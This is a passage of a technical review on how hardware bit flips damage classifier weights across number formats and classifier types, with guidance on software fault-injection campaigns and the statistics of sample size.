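The top exponent bit is 0 in any FP32 number between −2 and 2, a range that includes nearly every weight. Flipping that bit multiplies most such weights by 2^128 and turns those of size 1 to 2 into infinity or "not a number", a code for an invalid result. BF16 has the same exponent bits and therefore the same problem. In FP16, the flip multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768, which is still large enough to outweigh everything else in a layer.

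A bit flip cannot move an integer weight outside the format's range. In an 8-bit format with a step of 1/127, a weight of 0.5 is stored as 64. Flipping the top bit subtracts 128 and gives −64, or about −0.5. In two's complement, this flip shifts any weight by 128 steps, so 0.9 becomes about −0.11. In floating point, flipping the top bit reverses the sign, so 0.9 would become −0.9.

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, simulated independent bit flips in small networks for images, spoken keywords and machine sounds, with about 100 trials per error rate. FP32 and FP16 networks did no better than guessing at an error rate of around 10⁻⁵. Integer networks tolerated higher rates, and networks with 1-bit weights remained usable up to about 10⁻³.

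The number of weights largely explains the error rate at which the floating-point networks failed. A network with 784 inputs, one layer of 256 neurons and ten outputs, like those used here for handwritten digits, has about 203,000 weights. At p = 10⁻⁵, an average of two weights have a flipped top exponent bit. A network with 5.5 million weights would average two such flips at about p = 4 × 10⁻⁷, so the threshold of 10⁻⁵ does not apply to larger floating-point models.

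### The average damage in integer weights

For integers, a short calculation gives the average damage. Let V be the place value of a bit. A flip changes the integer by V or −V, depending on whether the bit was 0 or 1. Since the flip happens with probability p, the variance of the change is p(1 − p)V². The variances of independent flips add up, and the squared place values are 1, 4, 16 and so on up to 4^(B−1), which sum to (4^B − 1)/3. Multiplying each weight's error by its input gives the variance of the layer's sum, measured in squared steps:

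p(1 − p) × (4^B − 1)/3 × |x|²

Bacellar and colleagues derive this formula and add a second term for the average shift. On average, flips change a stored integer v by −p(1 + 2v), which moves large positive and negative integers toward zero. At p = 1%, this shrinks the weights by about 2%, which matters much less than the random part of the error unless many shifts add up in the same direction.

For the three-weight classifier at 8 bits and p = 1%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.17 in the score, but a typical device would not show an error of that size. With only 24 stored bits, 79% of devices have no flip, and a flip in a top bit moves the score by 0.5 or 1. The variance is more informative for a layer with thousands of weights, where many flips combine.

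The ratio of the flip variance to the rounding error, which is 1/12 of a squared step per weight, is 4p(1 − p)(4^B − 1). At 8 bits and p = 1%, flips cause about 2,600 times as much squared error as rounding. Stutz and colleagues measured both errors in an image classifier with 8-bit weights and found signal-to-noise ratios of 33.6 dB for rounding and −0.7 dB for flips at p = 1%. Every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so the 34.3 dB gap is a factor of about 2,700, close to the prediction.

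The same measurement, a ratio of 33.6 dB, implies that a typical weight in this network is about 14 steps from zero, while a flip in the top bit moves it by 128 steps. At p = 1%, the bit errors have slightly more power than the weights.

By this formula, bit flips and rounding contribute equally to the average error at p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶ for 8-bit weights and at about 10⁻³ for 4-bit weights. Below these rates, rounding contributes more. A few large errors can still do more harm than millions of tiny ones with the same total, so a flip can be damaging even when the average error is low.

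### Why fewer bits do not reduce the damage

The factor (4^B − 1)/3 is 21,845 at 8 bits and only 85 at 4 bits, which seems to favour short formats. But it counts in steps, and the steps of a 4-bit format are much larger. For weights between −1 and 1, the step is 1/127 at 8 bits and 1/7 at 4 bits. Multiplying by the squared step gives:

- 21,845 / 127² ≈ 1.35 at 8 bits
- 85 / 7² ≈ 1.73 at 4 bits

At the same bit-flip probability p, the 4-bit format has slightly more error variance than the 8-bit format. Going from 8 to 4 bits removes half of the flips, but these are in the lowest four bits, which together account for only 0.4% of the variance at 8 bits. The top bit alone accounts for 75%.

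Bacellar and colleagues conclude that lower precision improves resilience, and they rank plain integers by how fast the error grows with B. However, their own result for quantised weights includes the correction, since it multiplies the error variance by the square of the scale. With scales of 1/127 and 1/7, it gives the same 1.35 and 1.73. Shorter integer formats were still more resilient in their simulations. One likely reason is that with 1 or 2 bits, most weights sit near the ends of the range, so a flip is smaller relative to a typical weight. That benefit comes from how the weights are distributed, so rounding an existing 8-bit model to 4 bits need not produce it.

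Stutz and colleagues tested the effect of bit width more directly. They trained networks without quantisation, converted each to 8 bits and to 4 bits, and flipped each bit with a probability of 1%. One network misclassified 6.9% of test images at 8 bits and 7.2% at 4 bits. Another, trained with a looser limit on the size of its weights, misclassified 11.3% at 8 bits and 16.9% at 4 bits.

The Arduino experiment helps separate damage per flip from damage per weight. Its network had five hidden neurons and steered a small robot using readings from three distance sensors. Gracia-Morán and colleagues flipped every bit of every weight in turn and recorded how often an output changed at all and how often it changed by more than 5%. The last column below multiplies the share of changes above 5% by the number of bits per weight, which gives the relative risk per weight at equal p.

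| Weight format | Any change | Change above 5% | Relative risk per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 6.2% | 0.6% | 0.18 |
| BF16 | 10.2% | 1.2% | 0.19 |
| 8-bit integer | 2.6% | 1.9% | 0.15 |

BF16 looks twice as bad as FP32 per flip, but the two are practically equal per weight because the 16 bits that BF16 drops hardly ever matter. Gracia-Morán and colleagues argue that shorter formats are safer because they have fewer bits that can go wrong. Calculated per weight, that advantage is small for 8-bit integers and absent for BF16. The network's neurons also used the tanh function, which protects floating-point formats because its output stays between −1 and 1 however large a weight becomes. Many image classifiers have no such limit between layers.

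Storing fewer bits still has practical benefits. A 4-bit model takes half the memory of an 8-bit one, so more of it fits on the chip, and the freed space can hold error-correcting bits or a second copy. Reading fewer bits also saves energy, and Stutz and colleagues note that this adds to the energy saved by lowering the voltage.

### Ranges and rounding rules

Two 8-bit models with the same accuracy on error-free hardware can differ greatly in accuracy once bits flip. Stutz and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained the same network design with each of several quantisation schemes and measured the robust test error, the share of test images misclassified after random bit flips, averaged over 50 error patterns. Random guessing would give an error of 90%.

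| Scheme | Error without flips | p = 0.05% | p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, one range for the whole network | 4.6% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| 8 bits, a symmetric range per layer | 4.4% | 5.5% | 24.8% |
| 8 bits, an asymmetric range per layer, signed | 4.4% | 6.5% | 40.8% |
| The same, unsigned | 4.4% | 7.0% | 17.0% |
| The same, unsigned, with proper rounding | 4.3% | 5.1% | 11.3% |
| 4 bits, unsigned, truncated | 5.8% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
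| 4 bits, unsigned, with proper rounding | 5.3% | 5.8% | 7.7% |

The largest gain comes from giving each layer its own range. With a single range, the largest weight in the network sets the step size for every layer. If that weight is 1 and another layer's weights never exceed 0.05, flipping a top bit in that layer causes an error of about 1, or 20 times the layer's largest weight. If the layer had its own range, the error would be only about 0.05.

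An asymmetric range runs from the smallest to the largest weight in the layer. With signed integers, it increased the classification error at both bit error rates, even though it is never wider than a symmetric range and so should reduce the damage further. Stutz and colleagues attribute the increase to the sign bit, which no longer matches the sign of the weight. Switching to unsigned integers reduced the error from 40.8% to 17.0% at p = 0.5%.

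The arithmetic does not fully support that explanation. Adding 128 converts a signed 8-bit integer to the unsigned form and inverts only its top bit, so a random flip shifts the weight by the same amount in both forms. The scheme in the experiment adds 127 instead, which can change the direction of a shift but not its size. Each row also comes from a separately trained network, and the published spread only measures variation across the 50 error patterns, so some of the gap may come from differences between training runs. The case for separate ranges and proper rounding is stronger than the case for unsigned integers.

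Replacing truncation with proper rounding lowered the error at p = 0.5% from 17.0% to 11.3% at 8 bits, while the error without flips barely changed. A network trained with truncation learns to compensate for it, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the weakness. A version of the final scheme with symmetric ranges, which require less computation, had an error of 17.1%.

At 4 bits, the rounding rule determined whether the network worked at all. With truncation, the network's error rate was already 90.5% when p was 0.01%, which flips a bit in only one weight in 2,500, and more flips made no difference. This suggests that the network depended so closely on truncation that almost any disturbance broke it, or that the test mishandled truncated values. In either case, a developer should find out which rule the conversion software applies.

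Both 4-bit networks were trained with a limit on the size of their weights, and the 8-bit networks in the table were not, so the last row does not show that 4 bits are more robust than 8. With the same limit, an 8-bit network reached 7.0% at p = 0.5%, slightly better than the 7.7% at 4 bits.

At 8 bits, networks quantised after training were about as robust as those quantised during training. With the final scheme, the robust test error at p = 0.5% was 10.6% when quantising after training and 11.3% when quantising during it. A developer who has only a finished model can therefore still benefit from better ranges and rounding, provided that the conversion doesn't reduce accuracy.

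All these tests flipped bits only in the stored integers, but on a real device the step and the zero-point, which set the range, also occupy memory. Bacellar and colleagues show that a flip in the zero-point shifts every weight in the layer, while a flip in the step rescales them all. If the step is an FP32 number, a flip in its top exponent bit can ruin the whole layer. In a layer of 100,000 8-bit weights, a 32-bit step and an 8-bit zero-point make up only 0.005% of the bits, so a single random flip will rarely hit them. At p = 1%, however, each layer has a 33% chance that at least one of those 40 bits is wrong. Because they take up so little space, a program can keep several copies and compare them.

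## Choosing the kind of classifier

The number format limits how wrong one stored value can become. The kind of classifier determines how many later results depend on that value and how far each of them can shift the class scores. One wrong weight in a convolutional network can disturb results across the whole image, while one wrong entry in a lookup-table network affects only the inputs that select it.

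### Linear classifiers

Linear classifiers are simple enough that a short calculation gives their error rate under noise. *Linear Classification on Noisy Hardware* (Chelagamsetty, 2019) considers two kinds of fault in the sum of products that a linear classifier computes. Additive noise shifts the finished sum by a random amount. A gate failure removes one of the products or reverses its sign.

If the additive noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, an input whose score is a distance m from zero changes class with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, the three-weight example with its score of 1.0 changes class in 2.3% of runs, while an input with a score of 0.2 changes class in 34%. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on both the noise and how many inputs lie close to the boundary.

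The effect of gate failures depends on how the score is divided among the products, even when the margin is the same. In the example, the three products are 0.9, −0.2 and 0.3. If each has a 10% chance of reversing its sign, the class also changes 10% of the time, because the first product outweighs the other two together. If the same total score of 1.0 is spread evenly over 40 products of 0.025, the same failures lower it to 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.095, so it practically never falls below zero.

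Chelagamsetty proposes dividing the products into k groups, taking the sign of each group's sum and counting the signs. In simulations, this voting scheme greatly improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, but the comparison is doubtful. The stated noise model implies a standard deviation of σ/√k in each group, whereas the printed code uses σ/k, which is less than a third as much when there are ten groups. Adding the noisy group sums would also reproduce the original noisy score, so keeping only their signs discards information. Voting makes more sense against rare, enormous errors, such as a flipped exponent bit, because each group contributes only one vote.

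### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, often with 3 × 3 weights per channel. It uses the same weights at every position, so one wrong weight can disturb a whole map of activations. A wrong activation also spreads, reaching up to nine positions in every channel of the next 3 × 3 layer and up to 25 in the layer after that.

The function at the end of each layer can stop an error or let it through. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and passes positive ones unchanged, however large they are. A tanh or sigmoid function keeps its output within a fixed range. A step function has only two possible outputs, so an error of any size can only switch one for the other. Bacellar and colleagues compared these functions in small, fully connected networks with simulated bit flips. The ReLU networks failed at the lowest error rates,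 and the networks with step functions tolerated the highest.

They also modelled the effect of depth. If each layer multiplies the mean squared error it receives by a gain g and adds an error ν of its own, the total after L layers is ν(1 + g + g² + … + g^(L−1)). If g is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2ν. If g is 2, six layers produce 63ν. In the simulations, robustness fell steadily as depth increased from one to six layers.

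Wide networks fared worse than narrow ones. At p = 10⁻⁵, a network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40 percentage points of accuracy on handwritten digits, while one with 64 remained robust. Bacellar and colleagues attribute this to the average shift that flips cause, which adds up across a neuron's inputs. But these were FP32 networks, and the wide one has about 813,000 weights, compared with 51,000 in the narrow one. At this rate, about eight top exponent bits flip on average in the wide network and 0.5 in the narrow one. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of width in integer formats. The deeper networks also had more weights, so exponent flips may explain part of the effect of depth too.

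Networks in which at least 90% of the weights were zero consistently outperformed dense ones, even when the comparison accounted for storage. Zeros among a layer's inputs also help. In *SMART*, Rajappa, Reiter and colleagues (2023) skipped every multiplication with a zero input. This cut neutron-induced errors on a Raspberry Pi 4 by about 44%, although the ordinary version produced only 11 errors.

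### Binary networks

In a binary network, a bit flip changes a weight from +1 to −1 or the reverse. If the inputs are also ±1, this changes each product by exactly 2. No single flip is catastrophic, but small errors can build up from layer to layer.

In a neuron with 256 inputs at p = 1%, an average of 2.6 weights flip, and the resulting error in the sum has a standard deviation of about 3. If the weights and inputs are random, the sum itself typically lies about 16 from zero, so most neurons keep their output. Only those whose sums were already close to zero change. Under these assumptions, the share of neurons with a wrong output is approximately arccos(1 − 2p)/π, or 6.4%. The next layer then has wrong inputs as well as wrong weights, and the share rises to 17%. Training can move the sums away from zero, so a real network may do better.

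Bacellar and colleagues also tested binary convolutional networks on MLPerf Tiny, a suite of small tasks for edge devices. Networks in 8-, 16- and 32-bit floating point had already fallen to chance accuracy at p = 1%, the lowest rate in this comparison. The binary networks fell to chance at slightly higher rates.

### Lookup-table networks

A lookup-table network replaces the weighted sum with a small memory. It classifies an input in these steps:

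1. The program turns the input into bits, for example by comparing each pixel with a threshold.
2. Each table takes a fixed, pseudo-random sample of K bits and joins them into an address.
3. The table returns the single bit stored at that address. It needs 2^K entries to cover every possible address.
4. The returned bits become the inputs of the next layer of tables.
5. After the last layer, the program counts the 1s from the tables assigned to each class. The class with the most votes wins.

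Bacellar and colleagues used a version called the differentiable weightless network. The training procedure estimates how flipping a table entry would change the final error and adjusts the entries directly, so it needs no conventional weights.

A table with three inputs might store the entries 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 at the addresses 000 to 111. The input bits 1, 0 and 1 form the address 101, so the table returns 1. If that entry flips, the table returns 0 for 101 but is still correct for the other seven addresses. In an ordinary neuron, a flipped weight changes the sum for every input where the value it multiplies isn't zero.

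A table with six inputs has 64 entries, so one flipped entry affects 1.6% of lookups if all addresses are equally common. Bacellar and colleagues describe this as an exponential reduction in the error per fault as the number of inputs, K, grows. But a larger table also has more entries that can flip. At bit error rate p, a lookup with the correct address reads a wrong bit with probability p, whatever the table's size.

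The tables have an advantage because they amplify errors less. At p = 1%, about 1% of the first layer's outputs are wrong, compared with 6.4% in the random binary network. In the second layer, a wrong input bit makes a table read a different entry, but that entry often holds the same value as the correct one. With random six-input tables, about 3.9% of the second layer's outputs are wrong, compared with 17% in the binary network. Each wrong output then changes the final count by only one vote, which further limits the damage.

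The measured tolerance was high. The table shows the average accuracy lost on four MLPerf Tiny tasks: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, spoken keywords and machine sounds. The comparison at 0.1% used small, fully connected networks, and those at 10% and above used convolutional networks.

| Bit error rate | Lookup-table network | Comparison networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% or less | No measurable loss | Accuracy begins to fall |
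| 0.1% | About 0 points | About 62 points in FP32 and FP16 |
| 10% | 2 points | About 65 points, equivalent to guessing |
| 20% | 8 points | Equivalent to guessing |
| 50% | Equivalent to guessing | Equivalent to guessing |

The comparison at high error rates did not include an integer convolutional network. An 8-bit classifier from Stutz and colleagues still worked well at p = 1%, so convolutional networks do not always collapse at that rate. A fair test would have compared the lookup tables with a well-designed integer model.

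Model size cannot explain the result at p = 10%. The lookup-table network for digits takes up 6 KiB, compared with 25 KiB for the binary network and 795 KiB for FP32, so it has far fewer flipped bits at the same p, but they still make up 10% of its bits.

The simulations assumed that bits flip independently, and Bacellar and colleagues note that bursts of errors or failed memory rows could do more damage than their formulas predict. The simulations also flipped only the table entries, not the connections that determine which bits each table reads. An FPGA stores those connections in its configuration memory, where a flip could give a table the wrong signal for every input. The tasks were small, and nobody has yet shown that lookup tables alone can replace a large convolutional network or transformer.

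At extreme error rates, accuracy partly recovered in networks with an even number of layers. If every stored bit flips, the first layer returns the opposite of every correct bit. The second layer then looks up the opposite address in an inverted table. In the three-input example, opposite addresses hold opposite bits, so the two inversions cancel and the answer is correct. With an odd number of layers, one inversion remains and the final votes are reversed. Real tables have this symmetry only partly, so the networks with two, four and six layers did not recover fully. The effect has no obvious use, because a memory that gets more than half its bits wrong is broken.

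### Hyperdimensional classifiers

A hyperdimensional classifier encodes each input as a vector with hundreds or thousands of components. In the simplest version, each component is one bit. The program builds a vector for each class by encoding that class's training examples and taking a majority vote at each position. It then assigns a new input to the class whose vector differs from the input's in the fewest positions.

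Every position counts equally, so a flipped bit changes this distance by just 1. According to *HW/SW Co-design for Reliable TCAM-based In-memory Brain-inspired Hyperdimensional Computing* (2022), the flip barely changes what the vector represents. *Hyperdimensional Computing Nanosystem* (2018) explains that the encoding operations mostly keep the components independent, so a failure in one does not spread to the others.

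For example, suppose the vectors have 4,000 bits, and an input differs from the correct class in 1,600 positions and from the nearest wrong class in 1,800. If 10% of the bits in the class vectors flip, the expected distances become 1,680 and 1,840. The gap shrinks from 200 to 160, but its standard deviation is 27, so the predicted class almost never changes. With 500 bits and the same proportions, the gap after the flips is 20 and its standard deviation is 9.5, so the predicted class changes in about 2% of cases.

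Short vectors can also provide this tolerance. *A Brain-Inspired Low-Dimensional Computing Classifier for Inference on Tiny Devices* (2022) reports higher accuracy than hyperdimensional classifiers and comparable tolerance to bit errors, using vectors that are orders of magnitude shorter. The paper's explanation is that the bits in these shorter vectors are still equally important.

Components with several bits lose part of the benefit because their top bits again matter more than the others. In *MIMHD* (2021), 10% random bit flips reduced accuracy by 4.1% with 2-bit components and 12.4% with 8-bit components. *DistHD* (2023) reports that with 4,000 components and the same share of flips, a 1-bit classifier was about four times as robust as an 8-bit one and ten times as robust as a neural network. Memory failures can still harm hyperdimensional classifiers, as shown by studies surveyed in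 *Robust Hyperdimensional Computing Against Cyber Attacks* (Ma, Zhang and Jiao, 2023).

Most of this evidence comes from simulation, but *VeSGA* (Tahmasivand, Poursiami and colleagues, 2026) tested a hyperdimensional classifier on a ZCU104 FPGA board. The classifier takes graphs as input, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. Each node starts with a pseudo-random 8,192-bit code, chosen according to how well connected the node is. In each of three rounds, every bit of a node's vector takes the majority value among the node's original code and its neighbours' current vectors. The circuit then counts the 1s at each position over all nodes, and the program picks the class whose average training vector is most similar to the result.

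In a software model of the circuit, random bit flips changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points at rates up to 10⁻³, and by at most 1.4 points at a rate of 10⁻¹. The simulation flipped bits in the node vectors, codes and majority votes, but not in the stored class averages.

On the board, the team lowered the supply voltage of the FPGA's core from 0.85 V to 0.65 V, the voltage regulator's lowest setting. At the design clock of 187.5 MHz, the circuit still computed all 7,538 graphs exactly, and the dynamic energy per graph (the energy used above the idle level) halved. The total saving is proportionally smaller, because at full load and normal voltage the core draws only roughly 1 to 2 W above the idle level, which is itself about 4 W. Since no errors occurred, the experiment demonstrates the chip's safety margin but does not test the classifier's tolerance of errors.

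Errors appeared only when the team raised the clock speed at 0.65 V:

| Clock | What happened |
|---|---|
| 187.5 MHz | Every result was exact |
| 214 MHz | One of six processing units made errors in a group of 64 positions; accuracy did not change |
| 230 MHz | The same unit corrupted most positions; one of six datasets made the circuit hang |
| 250 MHz | Every dataset made the circuit hang, and only reprogramming the FPGA restored it |

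At 230 MHz, accuracy on the other five datasets stayed within one standard deviation of its normal value. That is a loose criterion, because the standard deviation across test splits is almost 9 points on the smallest dataset. The hangs came from the circuits that control the computation and move data, which redundancy in the vectors does not protect.

### Support vector machines and decision trees

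A linear support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin. For more than two classes, a program can train one machine per pair of classes and choose the class with the most votes. Garay Trindade, Garibotti and colleagues compared a support vector machine with a small neural network on an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller in *Assessment of Machine Learning Algorithms for Near-Sensor Computing under Radiation Soft Errors*. Both classified irises into three species. The team used a debugger to flip one bit per run, covering every bit of the processor registers that the programs used, at four moments during the computation.

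| Outcome | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 78% | 83% |
| Tolerable corruption | 2% | 1% |
| Crash | 18% | 15% |
| Critical corruption | 2% | 1% |

The small difference may come from the software. A code generator produced the neural network, while the support vector machine was an ordinary C program with fewer nested function calls. The team also assumed that the memory was protected, so they never flipped a stored weight. Crashes were the most common failure because registers often hold memory addresses, and a wrong address can stop any program, whatever it computes. When the team exposed the neural network to neutrons, 19 of the 24 faults they detected were crashes and three were critical.

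The same support vector method can fail differently on different hardware. *Assessment of a Hardware-Implemented Machine Learning Technique under Neutron Irradiation* reports that 27% of the errors were critical when the classifier ran on an FPGA. On the microcontroller, about 6% of the flips with a visible effect were critical. The 1% in the table is lower because it is a share of all injected flips, most of which had no effect.

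Decision trees confine errors in much the same way as lookup tables. A corrupted threshold matters only if the input reaches that branch and the feature value tested there lies between the correct and corrupted thresholds. An error at the root can affect any input, while one deep in the tree affects few. A random forest adds a vote among many trees. Possamai Bastos, Trindade and colleagues (2022) tested three small classifiers under neutrons in *Assessment of Tiny Machine-Learning Computing Systems Under Neutron-Induced Radiation Effects*, and the random forest made no misclassifications. But all three classifiers sometimes needed a hardware reset. Neutron tests also tend to produce few faults. If a test yields 24 faults and none is critical, the true critical share could still be as high as 12%.

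### What tolerance costs in accuracy

A tolerant classifier is worth choosing only if it is more accurate at the device's own error rate. At p = 0.05%, the best 8-bit scheme that Stutz and colleagues tested without weight limits lost 0.8 points of accuracy, so even a perfectly tolerant alternative would beat it only if its accuracy were within 0.8 points of the network's fault-free accuracy. A board at its rated settings makes far fewer errors, so almost any loss of fault-free accuracy would outweigh the benefit of tolerance there.

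Hyperdimensional classifiers often lose more accuracy than that. Tahmasivand and colleagues report fault-free accuracies from 23.4% on a set of enzymes to 85.1% on a set of small molecules. Their classifier reached 63.2% on NCI1, another molecular dataset, and they acknowledge that a graph neural network does better. The enzymes fall into six classes, so guessing would score about 17%, and a loss of 1.4 points on that dataset would be about a fifth of the classifier's gain over guessing.

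Binary and lookup-table networks give up less accuracy on small tasks. Bacellar and colleagues describe the loss as small, and on spoken keywords their FP32 network started out only slightly more accurate than the binary one. These networks suit a device that must run at very low voltage or has little memory. Three copies of the lookup-table network for digits would take up 18 KiB in total, less than a single copy of the binary network, and the device could combine their outputs by voting.

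## Measuring the damage by injecting faults in software

Fault injection means deliberately introducing errors to see how they change the output. Doing it in software needs no special equipment, and a script can repeat it thousands of times on a trained classifier. Every run starts with an error already present, so the result is the share of errors that do harm. Multiplying that share by the device's error rate gives the rate of harmful errors. If 1% of flipped weight bits change the predicted class and the weight memory has ten flips a year, the device will have a harmful flip about once every ten years.

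### The procedure

1. Run the classifier without errors on a fixed set of inputs and save the raw scores as well as the classes. Do this twice, because any difference between the two runs would later look like a fault.
2. Choose where to inject: weights, inputs, activations or the results of single instructions.
3. Choose the error pattern, such as one flipped bit, a given bit error rate or a measured map of weak cells.
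4. Inject the error and run the classifier with a time limit, so that a hang doesn't stop the campaign.
5. Compare the output with the saved one and record the outcome: no effect, tolerable corruption, critical corruption, or a crash or hang.
6. Restore the correct values and repeat with a new random error. Record the location, bit, input and random seed each time, so that anyone can reproduce an odd result.

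NVIDIA's guide to NVBitFI, a tool that injects errors into GPU programs, recommends starting with a few dummy runs in which the tool is active but injects nothing. Any crash or changed output in these runs comes from the tool.

| Where the error goes | What it stands for | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A flipped bit in flash, DRAM or on-chip memory | Until the device reloads the weight |
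| Inputs | A flipped bit in the buffer that holds the image or sound | One inference |
| Activations | A flipped bit in a buffer between layers | One inference |
| Instruction results | A fault in a register, an arithmetic unit or the logic that controls them | One operation, or every use if the damage is permanent |

A corrupted weight is the same for every input, so one injected error can be evaluated on the whole test set. The effect of a corrupted activation depends on the input, so each trial needs both a fault location and an input, as Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) explain in *TreeFI*.

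Critical errors from bit flips in weights can be counted in two ways. Suppose a flip changes the predicted class of 10 images out of 10,000. We can count the flip as critical for 0.1% of the images, or count it as one full critical error because it changes the class of at least one image. The second count rises with the size of the test set, so testers should report which one they use.

A fault-injection study should also report the network's number format. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) compares two published experiments that seem to contradict each other. Accuracy dropped sharply at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁷ in one, but began to fall only above 10⁻⁵ in the other. Huang and colleagues consider both results correct and attribute the difference mainly to quantisation.

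### What each kind of tool can reach

The simplest tools work inside PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. *PyTorchFI* changes weights or activations while the model runs and needs as few as three lines of code. It may no longer be maintained, since in 2025 its entry in the software index Ecosyste.ms, *pytorchfi*, still listed 25 July 2024 as the date of the last code change. A short script can also inject faults into weights by copying them, flipping some bits and restoring the originals afterwards. On an Edge TPU, a developer can change the weights in the TensorFlow Lite file before compiling it, but this doesn't simulate faults in the chip's buffers or arithmetic.

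*(WiP) LLTFI* (Chan, Agarwal and Pattabiraman, 2021) describes a tool that works one level lower, on the intermediate code that a compiler produces from C/C++, TensorFlow or PyTorch programs.

NVBitFI picks one instruction at random from those an NVIDIA GPU executes and alters the result in its register, a small storage slot inside the processor. It can flip one bit or two adjacent bits, or replace the result with a random value or zero. The tool also works on closed-source libraries.

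NVIDIA's guide to the NVBitFI fault injector includes commands for the Jetson Nano, but they rely on old software. NVBitFI depends on NVBit, a tool that inserts extra code into GPU programs. The guide uses NVBit 1.5.5, while NVIDIA is still developing the tool and released version 1.8 in April 2026, according to the *NVBit* release page. NVIDIA warns that version 1.7 brought several breaking changes, so the injector may need repairs before it runs on a current Jetson. NVIDIA also describes NVBit as a research prototype with no guarantee of support.

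Some researchers write their own injector on top of NVBit. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) uses a custom injector because existing tools mainly cover single transient faults and permanently faulty registers. The injector flips bits in an instruction's input and restores them afterwards to imitate an intermittent fault.

None of these tools can directly alter the circuits that schedule threads or the buffers that programs cannot address. Simulators can, but they take much longer. In *GPU Reliability Assessment*, Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) needed 10 machine-days for their NVBitFI experiments and 1,258 for the same programs on a simulator that models registers and caches. Simulating the circuits themselves is slower still. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues cite an estimate of 480,000 hours, or 55 years, for one matrix-multiplication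 experiment.

Two methods make fault injection faster. One is to build the accelerator on an FPGA and inject the faults there, as ehw-fit's *ZYNQ NVDLA Fault Injection* does with a modified version of an open accelerator design. The other is to learn typical error patterns from detailed injection and replay them in fast software. *Fast and Accurate Error Simulation for CNNs against Soft Errors* (Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach.

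The level at which faults are injected can change the conclusions. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, tested three image classifiers, with and without software protection. When they flipped single weight bits in PyTorch, at most about 10% of the faults were critical and none caused a crash. When they injected permanent faults at the instruction level on an RTX 3060 Ti, up to 31% were critical and up to 47.5% caused a crash or hang, mostly because a corrupted register led to an illegal memory access. The ranking of the protection methods also differed between the two levels.

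The two campaigns, however, differ in the faults they inject as well as the tools they use. One changes a single stored number, while the other forces a bit in a register or arithmetic unit to a fixed value for the whole run. The higher share of critical faults shows that flipped weights are a poor substitute for damaged logic, but PyTorch-level injection may still measure the effect of flipped weights accurately.

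Yang and colleagues compared NVBitFI with their simulator on 11 GPU programs for tasks such as image processing, data mining and physics simulation. The two methods gave different results for which program was more vulnerable in 23 of the 55 possible pairs. In one program, 74% of NVBitFI's injections caused silent corruption, but the rate in the simulator was close to zero. NVBitFI alters only values that an instruction has just produced, whereas the simulator also flips bits that the program never uses. An instruction-level result is therefore a weak basis for deciding which of two programs needs protection more.

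### How many injections a campaign needs

If a share s of n independent injections is critical, the margin of error is about z × √(s(1 − s)/n), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. With 2,000 injections and 1% critical outcomes, the 95% margin is ±0.44 percentage points. Because only 20 outcomes are critical, a more careful interval is slightly asymmetric, from 0.65% to 1.54%.

| True critical share | 95% margin with 2,000 injections | Injections for a margin of one fifth of the share |
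|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±1.3 points | 860 |
| 1% | ±0.44 points | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | ±0.14 points | 96,000 |

The last row of the middle column is unreliable because it is based on about two critical outcomes. Every row of the last column corresponds to roughly 90 to 100 critical outcomes. Running a campaign until it produces 100 critical outcomes therefore gives their share to within about 20%, however rare they are.

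If no outcome is critical, the formula wrongly gives a margin of error of zero. The 3/n rule for error-free memory tests applies here too. If a share s of faults is critical, the probability of seeing no critical outcomes in n injections is (1 − s)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when s is about 3/n. After 2,000 injections with no critical outcome, the true share could still be about 0.15%.

Many studies fix the sample size in advance, using a formula from *Statistical Fault Injection* (Leveugle and colleagues, 2009). For N possible faults and a desired margin e, it gives:

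n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (z² s(1 − s)))

The share s is not known beforehand, so the cautious choice is to assume 50%, which gives the largest n. In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues show that this can require far more injections than necessary. With 50,000 possible faults, a margin of 0.1 points and 99% confidence, the formula gives 48,542 injections, or 97% of all the faults. If s is really 1%, about 28,400 would be enough. They therefore inject faults in stages and recalculate the margin after each stage. They also warn against using a margin of 5 points for rare failures, because an estimate of 0.16% would then mean anything from 0 to 5.16%.

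A sample of faults large enough to assess a whole network can be far too small to assess one of its layers. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues show this in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* for ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 17.2 million possible faults in its weights. A sample of 16,625 faults gives a margin of error of 1 percentage point for the whole network, but only 27 of them fall in the first layer. Even if all 27 were harmless, the share of critical faults in that layer could be as high as 11%.

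Reaching the same margin of error for every bit position in every layer takes 4.9 million injections. Ruospo and colleagues cut this to 207,837 by assuming that flips which barely change a weight are rarely critical and so need fewer trials. They checked the method by injecting every possible fault, which took 37 days, and the results agreed.

Bires and colleagues also account for the value that the flip corrupts. In 32-bit floating point, flipping the same bit can be harmless for one value and very damaging for another. Their method divides the values in each layer into ranges within which a flip has a similar effect. It injects more faults into ranges that are common or hard to predict, then weights each range's result by how often the range occurs. On the activations of a small classifier, this took 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and over seven hours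 for an earlier method. The results stayed within 1 point of an exhaustive test. The gain may be smaller for plain integers, where flipping a given bit always shifts the value by the same amount, but Bires and colleagues have not tested integer formats.

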